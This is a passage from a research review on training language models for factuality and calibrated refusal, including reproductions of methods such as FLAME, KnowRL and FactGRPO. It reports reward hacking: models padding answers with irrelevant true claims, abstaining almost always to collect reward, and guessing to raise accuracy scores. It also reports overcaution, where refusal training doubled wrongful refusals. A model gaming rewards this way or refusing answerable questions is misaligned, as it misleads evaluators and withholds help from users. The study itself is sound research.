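**FLAME.** *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) began with an experiment on Llama-2-7B. The model's own biographies had a FactScore of 39.1%, and those it wrote with retrieved documents had 55.4%. Yet training on the retrieval-based biographies produced a less factual model (35.7%) than training on the model's own (37.9%). DPO with the retrieval-based biographies preferred over the model's own lowered the score to 23.5%. This fits the later finding in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* that training on true but unfamiliar text can do harm.

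FLAME therefore sorts instructions into those that need facts and those that don't. In the SFT stage, the model learns from its own answers to factual instructions and from human answers to the rest. The DPO stage uses some answer pairs ranked by how well they follow instructions and others ranked by factual precision. On Llama-2-70B, Lin and colleagues reported a biography FactScore of 47.9%, against 42.3% for standard training. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers in 51.2% of comparisons, so the gain in factuality did not seem to reduce helpfulness.

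**FactAlign** (Huang and Chen, 2024) replaced DPO with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers to compare. An answer counted as good if its F1@100 exceeded 0.75. FactAlign also labelled individual sentences, counting a sentence as good only if all its claims had support. On Gemma-2B, F1@100 rose from 61.7% to 86.5%, mainly because the answers got longer. Claims per answer doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. At those rates, unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to about 28.

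**KnowRL.** The remaining methods use RL. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Their reward is a sum:

$$r = r_{format} + r_{correct} + r_{fact}$$

The format term is +1 or −1. The correctness term is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which reduces the incentive to guess. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns an average correctness reward of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which is more than the +1 for abstaining only when $p$ is above 2/3. The last term is the share of claims in the chain of thought that an external knowledge source supports.

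Ren and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered 5 questions correctly both before and after.

**FactGRPO.** This is Amatya and colleagues' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Its reward for an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$ is

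$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,w$$

or −1 if the answer lacks the required format. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The main version sets $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised average precision over six test sets from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer.

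**FAITH.** Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, put an estimate of the model's uncertainty into the prompt. For each training question they drew six answers, then computed the share that matched the reference answer and the semantic entropy. These two numbers place the question in one of four "knowledge states":

| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
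| At least one is correct | Knowledge, honest | Knowledge, not honest |
| None is correct | No knowledge, honest | No knowledge, not honest |

"Honest" here only means consistent, so a model that gives the same wrong answer six times counts as honest. Tan and colleagues would call this a self-consistent error, which semantic entropy misses.

The prompt then contains the question, followed by a line labelled "Self-Eval" that describes the state in words. Dong and colleagues argue that a model can use words better than raw uncertainty scores. With SFT alone, precision (the share of correct answers among questions the model "knows") was 72.3% with words and 70.2% with numbers. No reference answer is available when a user asks a new question, so a separately trained model predicts the state from the question.

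The RL reward gives 1 for a correct answer and adds +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on the state. As the formula is written, the state belongs to the question, so this second term is the same for every answer to that question and can't favour one over another. A final stage corrects answers using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. With Llama-3-8B, the full system averaged 74.3% precision across three datasets, compared with 61.5% for ordinary SFT.

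### Each method in its original setup

Amatya and colleagues used the released code, data and models where these existed. The main comparisons were:

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography FactScore, gain over standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: share of comparisons won against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100, Gemma-2B trained again | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
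| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: precision, gain from the RL stage | +1.20 points | +0.33 points |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the methods. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. The FactAlign run left out the general conversation data used in the original, and Huang and Chen had themselves found no gain without it. But the FactAlign model they released for Llama-3-8B beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100 on 190 prompts, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The original paper reported a larger gain of 7.3 points, on an earlier set of prompts.

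FLAME's factuality gain also held up in the retest, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, but the model's answers to general instructions became less helpful. The drop in helpfulness could come from a flaw in the method or from the retest's substitutes for the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and for the original GPT-4 judge, which no longer existed.

KnowRL reproduced best on its headline number, which turned out to mean very little. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model answered 449 and got 9 right, which is 2.0%. The released KnowRL model answered 35 and got 2 right, which is 5.7%. Its abstention rate went from 10% to 93%. (The April 2026 version of the KnowRL paper gives a smaller rise, from 2.1% to 2.8%, which matches 5 correct answers out of 239 attempts and then out of 178.)

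Repeating KnowRL's training produced models that abstained either almost always or almost never. Four runs ended with the model abstaining on 97% to 100% of training questions. These runs either used the released learning rate, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped the SFT stage that should precede RL. A fifth run, which included that stage and used the paper's settings, abstained on only 0.2%. The first four models abstained so often because a model that is rarely right gets more reward by never answering. The fifth would also have gotten more reward by abstaining, but the SFT stage had taught it to answer almost everything, so it probably produced too few refusals for RL to reinforce. The same reward can therefore lead to constant refusal or almost none, depending on training settings unrelated to what the model knows.

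### One model, one set of tests

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used LoRA adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights and keep the original weights fixed. The short questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-4o graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Accuracy" below is the share of all questions answered correctly, and "untrained" means the instruction-tuned model before factuality training.

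| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 41.6% | 10.8% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 42.4% | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% | 11.1% | 48.9% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 12.4% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 23.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
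| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.0% | 2.9% | 17.5% |

FLAME raises accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but not by increasing the model's knowledge. The untrained model attempted 188 questions and got 34 right, while the FLAME-trained model attempted 149 and got 32 right. Wrong answers fell from 154 to 117, so someone who is harmed by wrong answers might still prefer the FLAME-trained model.

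FactGRPO and FAITH had the opposite effect. FactGRPO got 18 more questions right than the untrained model, but its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534. FAITH got 15 more right but gave 951 wrong answers. The untrained model had refused most of the questions it couldn't answer, which alerted users to them. FactGRPO removed about half of those refusals, and FAITH removed all of them. These two versions would rank first on SimpleQA by accuracy alone, but they are the worst two for anyone who has to find the errors.

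On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18. These losses came before RL, since accuracy after the SFT stage alone was already 16.5% for FAITH and 23.6% for FactGRPO. In general, the stage after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT already sets the format and length of the answers, which leaves the later objective little to change. They also found no clear difference between methods that train on answers collected beforehand (FLAME and FactAlign) and those that use RL.

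The long answers were biographies and responses to general factual prompts, scored with VeriScore. The following results are for 490 biographies. Precision is averaged over answers, and an answer that makes no claims scores 0. The last two columns give credit only for supported claims that a language model also judged relevant.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
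|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its answers contained very few claims. Apart from this artefact, the only statistically significant gain was FactGRPO's 1.7-point increase in F1 after the relevance filter, and it was no longer significant when $K$ was 23 instead of 20. On the 248 general prompts, no method was significantly better than the untrained model by any measure.

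### Length, format and brevity

Most of this behaviour follows from the training examples and rewards. FAITH's training targets are the short reference answers of quiz datasets. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after SFT and was still 3 words after RL. The labels for FAITH's reward model also count any answer contained in the reference answer as correct, even if it is incomplete.

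KnowRL's reward suits short questions with a known answer. On open-ended prompts, the model never produced the tags that the format term checks for, and the factual term looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which a question doesn't have. The correctness grade was the only part of the reward that varied, and the trained model's biographies were longer and less precise than the untrained model's. Ren and colleagues' experiments had already suggested that the factual term does little to reduce wrong answers. With only the format and correctness terms, 60.7% of SimpleQA answers were wrong, compared with 57.7% with the full reward and 80.7% with only the format and factual terms.

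FactGRPO's reward can also favor answers padded with true but less relevant claims. Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of someone the model knows little about, and an answer makes six claims about the person, four of them supported. Its precision term is 4/7, or 0.57, because the denominator is the number of claims plus one. Adding 14 true claims about the person's profession raises the term to 18/21, or 0.86. If the judge likes the shorter answer and dislikes the padded one, the relevance term adds 0.10 to the shorter answer, but its total of 0.67 is still below 0.86. An answer that only admits ignorance makes no claims, so it gets 0, or 0.10 if the judge prefers it.

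Amatya and colleagues found real answers like this in a first FactGRPO run, which left out the relevance term. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information on him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. Even when every claim is relevant, the "+1" in the denominator favours longer answers. One fully supported claim gives 0.50, four give 0.80 and nineteen give 0.95.

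Whether FactGRPO training makes models pad their answers is less clear. In the reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for versions that wrote long answers. Runs with and without the relevance term gave nearly the same results, but both training runs were short. The best evidence of padding comes from the longer training in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Rewarding only precision and detail raised precision to 74.5%, but a judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model in only 36.9% of comparisons. Rewarding precision and relevance gave figures of 68.1% and 54.4%. The relevance term can therefore help when training is long enough, although it is too small to outweigh a lot of padding.

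*Think Through Uncertainty* gives relevance more weight. Its reward adds together a relevance label of 0 or 1, the share of claims that are verifiable, and the share of claims that match the model's reasoning, so an irrelevant answer loses as much reward as one with no verifiable claims.

Amatya and colleagues also scored the answers from every version of the model with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest only because all the others lacked its required format and got −1. If these rewards measured the same thing, their rankings would agree much more often.

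### Checking the metrics

FactGRPO's reward uses VeriScore, so both count irrelevant claims. Filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general prompts for every version that wrote long answers. VeriScore also counted bare song titles as claims and gave separate credit to near-copies such as "was a community leader" and "was an community leader".

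Other choices moved the scores further than any training method did, setting aside FAITH's one-line answers:

- **Evidence.** When the checker used the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35% to 14%. FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.
- **The assumed length of a full answer.** For the same biographies by the untrained model, F1 was 0.44 with $K = 5$ and 0.33 with $K = 29$. Some researchers set $K$ to the median number of claims among the models they compare, so adding a model can change everyone's score.
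- **Empty answers.** FAITH's precision on general prompts was 10% if answers without claims counted as 0, and 78% if they were left out.
- **The grader.** Replacing GPT-4o with an open model changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades for a version, although the large losses of FAITH and FactGRPO remained.

Even with the same settings, two VeriScore runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

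Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so real precision is probably higher than the tables suggest. Similarly, the relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it overstates the amount of padding. With 50 claims per version, the sample was too small to show whether these errors affect all versions equally.

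Many of the wrong rejections happen because a source is missing, since VeriScore treats a true claim without retrieved support the same as a false one. *FARCA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem during training. Its checker gives each claim a support score $h$ between 0 and 1, and FARCA rescales this to $2h - 1$, so a neutral verdict counts as 0 and only contradicted claims count against the answer. It also weights each verdict based on how much the verdict depends on key sentences in the evidence.

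### How far the negative result reaches

The study is stronger evidence against some of the published claims than against the methods themselves. The released KnowRL model clearly shows that accuracy on attempted questions rose because the model abstained more. FAITH claims to improve factuality in general, but a model that answers a request for a biography with three words doesn't support that claim, even if the method works on quiz questions. Neither conclusion depends on how long anyone trained a new model.

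The common test is weaker evidence. Each method had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. FactGRPO's original experiments used the same Llama model but updated all its weights for about nine times as many steps. For FAITH, the test covered about a fifth of the data in the RL stage and left out the final retrieval stage. FLAME's central idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, but in this test its factual training answers came from Llama-2-70B. A method could fail under these conditions and still work when trained as designed. On SimpleQA there was also little to measure, since the untrained model got only 34 questions right.

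There is some outside evidence that RL of this kind can work. Luo and colleagues used a VeriScore-based reward like FactGRPO's and a simpler search-based reward as baselines for their own method. In the biography results given earlier, RL with a search-based reward produced about half the gain of their method, and they had no reason to favour this baseline. But their score also relies on counts of correct claims, so it could have some of the same faults.

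The original papers have gaps as well. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has no human check of its results and uses VeriScore for both training and testing, though in different implementations. KnowRL's main comparison rests on 5 correct answers. The large published gains probably overstate how much factuality improved, and the effects of full-length training are still unknown.

The common test does not show how well the methods work on larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model can answer few of the questions in SimpleQA, so training has little knowledge to bring out. A larger model might gain more from the same method, or might already have most of the benefit without it. The only large model in the study was the 70-billion-parameter one used to rebuild FLAME, where the factuality gain was about half its published size. Ren and colleagues report that KnowRL also reduces wrong answers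 on a 14-billion-parameter model, but Amatya and colleagues did not test that version.

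## Training a model to decline questions it cannot answer

In Amatya and colleagues' tests, several training methods changed a model's refusal rate much more than its knowledge. Other researchers deliberately train models to refuse. They identify the questions a model gets wrong, replace the training answers to them with "I don't know" or add a hedge, and fine-tune the model on the result. The aim is honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, which doesn't require teaching it new facts.

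### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

Two papers from late 2023 established the approach. In one, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answers with the reference answers. They kept every reference answer as the training target but followed it with a question asking whether the model was sure it had answered accurately. The target reply was "I am sure" if the model's own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After training, the model answers first and then replies to the follow-up question. Its confidence combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer.

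The R-Tuning paper reports average precision (AP), which is computed by sorting the answers by confidence, noting the share correct so far at each correct answer, and averaging those shares. On exam questions from subjects outside the training set, LLaMA-13B had an AP of 77.4 after R-Tuning and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were less reliable for smaller models, and on one set of factual questions LLaMA-7B had a lower AP after R-Tuning (74.6) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78.1). The 13B model also refused 96% to 98% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But this test had only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

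A second version of R-Tuning chose the labels without reference answers. It sampled ten answers per question, computed their entropy, and marked the more uncertain half of the questions "unsure". Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning followed by self-consistency over ten samples. This version of R-Tuning had the higher AP in all twelve comparisons and needed no resampling after training. But AP also rises with accuracy, and the R-Tuned models were generally more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the confidence ranking itself improved.

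Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, drew ten answers from Llama-2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 trivia questions. The simplest version of their method trained the model to give one of its own correct answers if at least one of the ten was right, and a fixed apology otherwise. A "confidence" version put a phrase about the model's certainty before each correct answer. A "multisample" version trained on all ten samples, with an apology in place of each wrong one, so a question the model got right seven times contributed seven answers and three apologies.

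Their metrics compare the model before and after training:

- **Prudence** covers questions that the model answered correctly neither before nor after. It is the share of these that the trained model declines.
- **Over-conservativeness** covers questions that the model answered correctly before. It is the share of these that the trained model declines.
- **Honesty** is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).

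A model that always answers has an honesty score of 50%, and so does one that always refuses. The results on new trivia questions were:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Simple relabelling | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
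| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Accuracy here includes correct but hedged answers. Training beat the prompt, but the version with the best honesty score also refused about one in six questions that the model used to get right, and almost one in four on a second set of questions.

### Why unfamiliar answers encourage guessing

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same 8,000 questions with the reference answers left in place. They estimate that about a quarter of these were answers the model could hardly be expected to know. They then tested it on 1,000 questions that the original model had answered with 100% accuracy. The fine-tuned model scored 87.7%, while the versions trained to refuse scored about 96%.

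The usual explanation, which *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also gives for its own results, is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make specific statements without knowing whether they are true. Fine-tuning is long enough to teach this habit but too short to teach the facts reliably, because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier experiments, including one by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which training on unknown facts increased hallucination.

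Kaplan and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation, that fine-tuning interferes with facts the model has already stored. The drop to 87.7% fits this explanation at least as well, because the model had known those answers. Researchers should change the training text if the problem is guessing, but limit how far training can alter the weights if the problem is forgetting.

### Fitting the training text to the model

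The methods from 2023 treat a question as either known or unknown. A long answer usually contains both kinds of claim. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, split human-written training answers into claims and estimated how familiar each one was to the model. At each token $x$ of a claim $C$, they took the model's most likely alternatives and had a language-inference model sort them by meaning. The uncertainty of the claim is

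$$u(C) = 1 - \prod_{x \in C} \frac{P_{same}(x)}{P_{same}(x) + P_{contradict}(x)}$$

where $P_{same}$ is the total probability of alternatives that keep the meaning and $P_{contradict}$ that of alternatives that contradict it. Suppose a claim hinges on a single number, to which the model gives a probability of 0.6, with 0.3 for conflicting numbers and 0.1 for words that change the subject. Then $u$ is $1 - 0.6/0.9 = 0.33$. Leaving out the last 0.1 avoids counting a mere choice of wording as doubt about the fact.

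Their first method, UNITcut, removes the quarter of claims with the highest $u$ and has another model rewrite what remains. They applied it to LFRQA, a set of long expert-style answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Compared with training on the original text, this raised the share of true claims from 50.2% to 70.5% on biographies and from 73.8% to 88.9% on WildHalu, which asks about real entities, many without a Wikipedia page. Qwen2.5-14B gained only 4.9 and 2.5 points on the same tests. GPT-4o, told to ignore whether the answers were true, judged the Llama model's answers less informative than before. UNITcut also removes a quarter of the claims no matter how much of the training text the model knows.

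The second method, UNITref, leaves the answer as it is and adds a "reflection" that lists the uncertain claims. This is close to error detection, since the user gets the whole answer and a list of what to check. The truth and detail of the answers did not change significantly. The models learned to flag claims with a high $u$ fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%, where 50% is chance. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of uncertain claims flagged and the share of certain claims left alone.) They flagged false claims with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 55%. Much of the problem was $u$ itself. Even when Wu and colleagues computed $u$ directly and picked the best cutoff, it separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 66%, so even a model that learned to reproduce $u$ perfectly would be a weak error detector.

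Becker and colleagues estimated a model's familiarity with a claim by asking it questions. Their method, Recall Rewrite, starts from human-written answers to 3,468 prompts. For each factual claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting answer. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen3-4B, this process kept about 79% of the factual claims. A second method, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's own answers and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.

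The tests covered 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu entities. "Supported" below is the share of supported claims in the model's answers, excluding questions it declined.

| Model | Biographies: refused | True claims | Supported | WildHalu: refused | True claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
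| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |
| Qwen 3 Instruct (Alibaba) | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% | 85 | 8,722 | 85.9% |

The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused to write half of the biographies. It made about half as many true claims as the model trained with standard SFT, and unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. For a user who can look people up elsewhere, that reduction is worth the loss of true claims. The paper's FActScore of 76.4% for these biographies overstates the method's performance because it counts every refusal as a fully supported answer. UNITcut made a smaller improvement, but with almost no loss of true claims or increase in refusals.

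The most informative experiment varied only the mix of known and unknown claims in the training answers. Each version of the training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This suggests that refusal examples do little if the other examples show the model answering without knowledge. Training text did about as much harm when half its claims were unknown to the model as when all were, so removing only some of the unknown claims might help little. However, the experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the answers in the 100% version were also longer.

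Becker and colleagues then tested refusals on matched sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, which R-Tuning's test lacked. Their precision and recall figures imply these refusal rates:

| Question set | Unanswerable, refused: standard SFT | Recall Rewrite | Answerable, refused: standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
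| Real questions with nouns replaced | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Wrongful refusals roughly doubled in every set. On questions with false premises, they rose by more than correct refusals did, so overall accuracy fell slightly. On the other two sets, the model got better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not, but a large part of the change came from refusing more readily. It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

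Ordinary post-training now produces many refusals too. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published checkpoints from successive stages. Becker and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version refused 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RL.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Models still guess even though developers can train them to decline questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pretraining creates the errors and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors did the work at OpenAI.

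The first half of the argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, which includes many birthdays. It can't infer a birthday it hasn't learned, so it produces a plausible one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

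Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may still rate "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains some false statements.

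They propose to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better on average only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the argument, misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 2/3.) KnowRL's reward, described earlier, follows the same rule with $t = 2/3$.

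The choice of grading can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. It had been right on 43% of the questions it had answered before this instruction, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Its refusals therefore helped predict which answers would be wrong. Treated as a confidence score with two levels, they have an AUROC of about 0.73, assuming that the instruction to guess did not change the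 answers it was already giving.

### Leading models when errors cost points

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a percentage point. The "score" columns subtract one point for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated | Score, not stated, with consistency check |
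|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last by accuracy but second when a point was deducted for each error, because it declined a third of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under both measures despite declining almost none, so knowledge still mattered more than declining when unsure. The models ran with default settings and no adjustment for cost, so small differences between them are unreliable. Newer models have overtaken these four since February.

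Stating the penalty helped all four models, but at the high thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below zero, even though they declined more often. They would have done better by refusing every question, so they were overconfident in deciding what to answer.

The consistency check in the last column is a simple form of post-hoc self-detection. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The check reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated the penalty, the check improved the score at every penalty level. With no penalty, the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.

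Some developers report scores that penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

### Replies to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) responded to the preprint in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In their view, a transformer continues text according to patterns among words, with no access to the world and no representation of what it knows, so better grading can change its style but can't teach it when to abstain. They propose an external "Licensing Oracle" that checks each claim against a structured knowledge base and blocks the answer if the claim fails. They report that the oracle prevented all false answers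 in their tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a model can't internally check a fact against the world, and the self-consistent errors described earlier show how much this matters. But their stronger claim, that the model has no internal basis for abstaining, doesn't fit the evidence. GPT-5-mini declined mainly questions it would have got wrong, and probes find information about truth in hidden states. These signals may be "only" statistical, as they say of token probabilities, but a useful confidence score needs only a statistical signal. An external checker is also limited to questions that its knowledge base covers.

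*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions and a calculator could answer what it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would not be much use as an assistant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and that grading makes it worse. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. If so, changing the public tests would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

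The argument is weaker in linking tests to training. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a method that reduces errors, but not that developers rejected such methods for this reason, or how much models would improve under different tests. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that behaves well when given one might still guess in ordinary use.

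### A threshold fixed in training

Refusal training turns a confidence estimate into a decision to answer or decline. The model returns its answer $a$ if its confidence $c$ exceeds some threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. The researchers who prepare the training data choose that threshold, often without saying what penalty for wrong answers it assumes. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if at least one in ten sampled answers was right, a threshold of 0.1. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, that threshold suits a test that deducts only $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ points for a wrong answer, a penalty far too lenient for medical questions.

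Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is asked 100 questions, and its confidence is 95% on 25 of them, 80% on 25, 60% on 25 and 20% on 25. One version has learned to decline whenever its confidence is below 50%. Another always answers and reports its confidence, and each user ignores answers below their own threshold.

| Cost of an error | Best threshold | Total score, fixed at 50% | Total score, user's choice |
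|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.75 | 63.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 10 | 25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −87.5 | 12.5 |

The fixed threshold is ideal for a user who loses one point per error. A user who loses nine points per error would be better off not using the model, even though its confidence estimates contain all the information they need. Retraining with a higher threshold would help this user but hurt the others.

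Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the prompt. This would also let each user choose how confident the model must be before it answers, but current models follow such thresholds poorly. A reported confidence level gives the user more information than a refusal. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the goal of honesty training as a model that reports a calibrated confidence before it answers. Researchers can use rewards to train a model to do this, as a later section describes.

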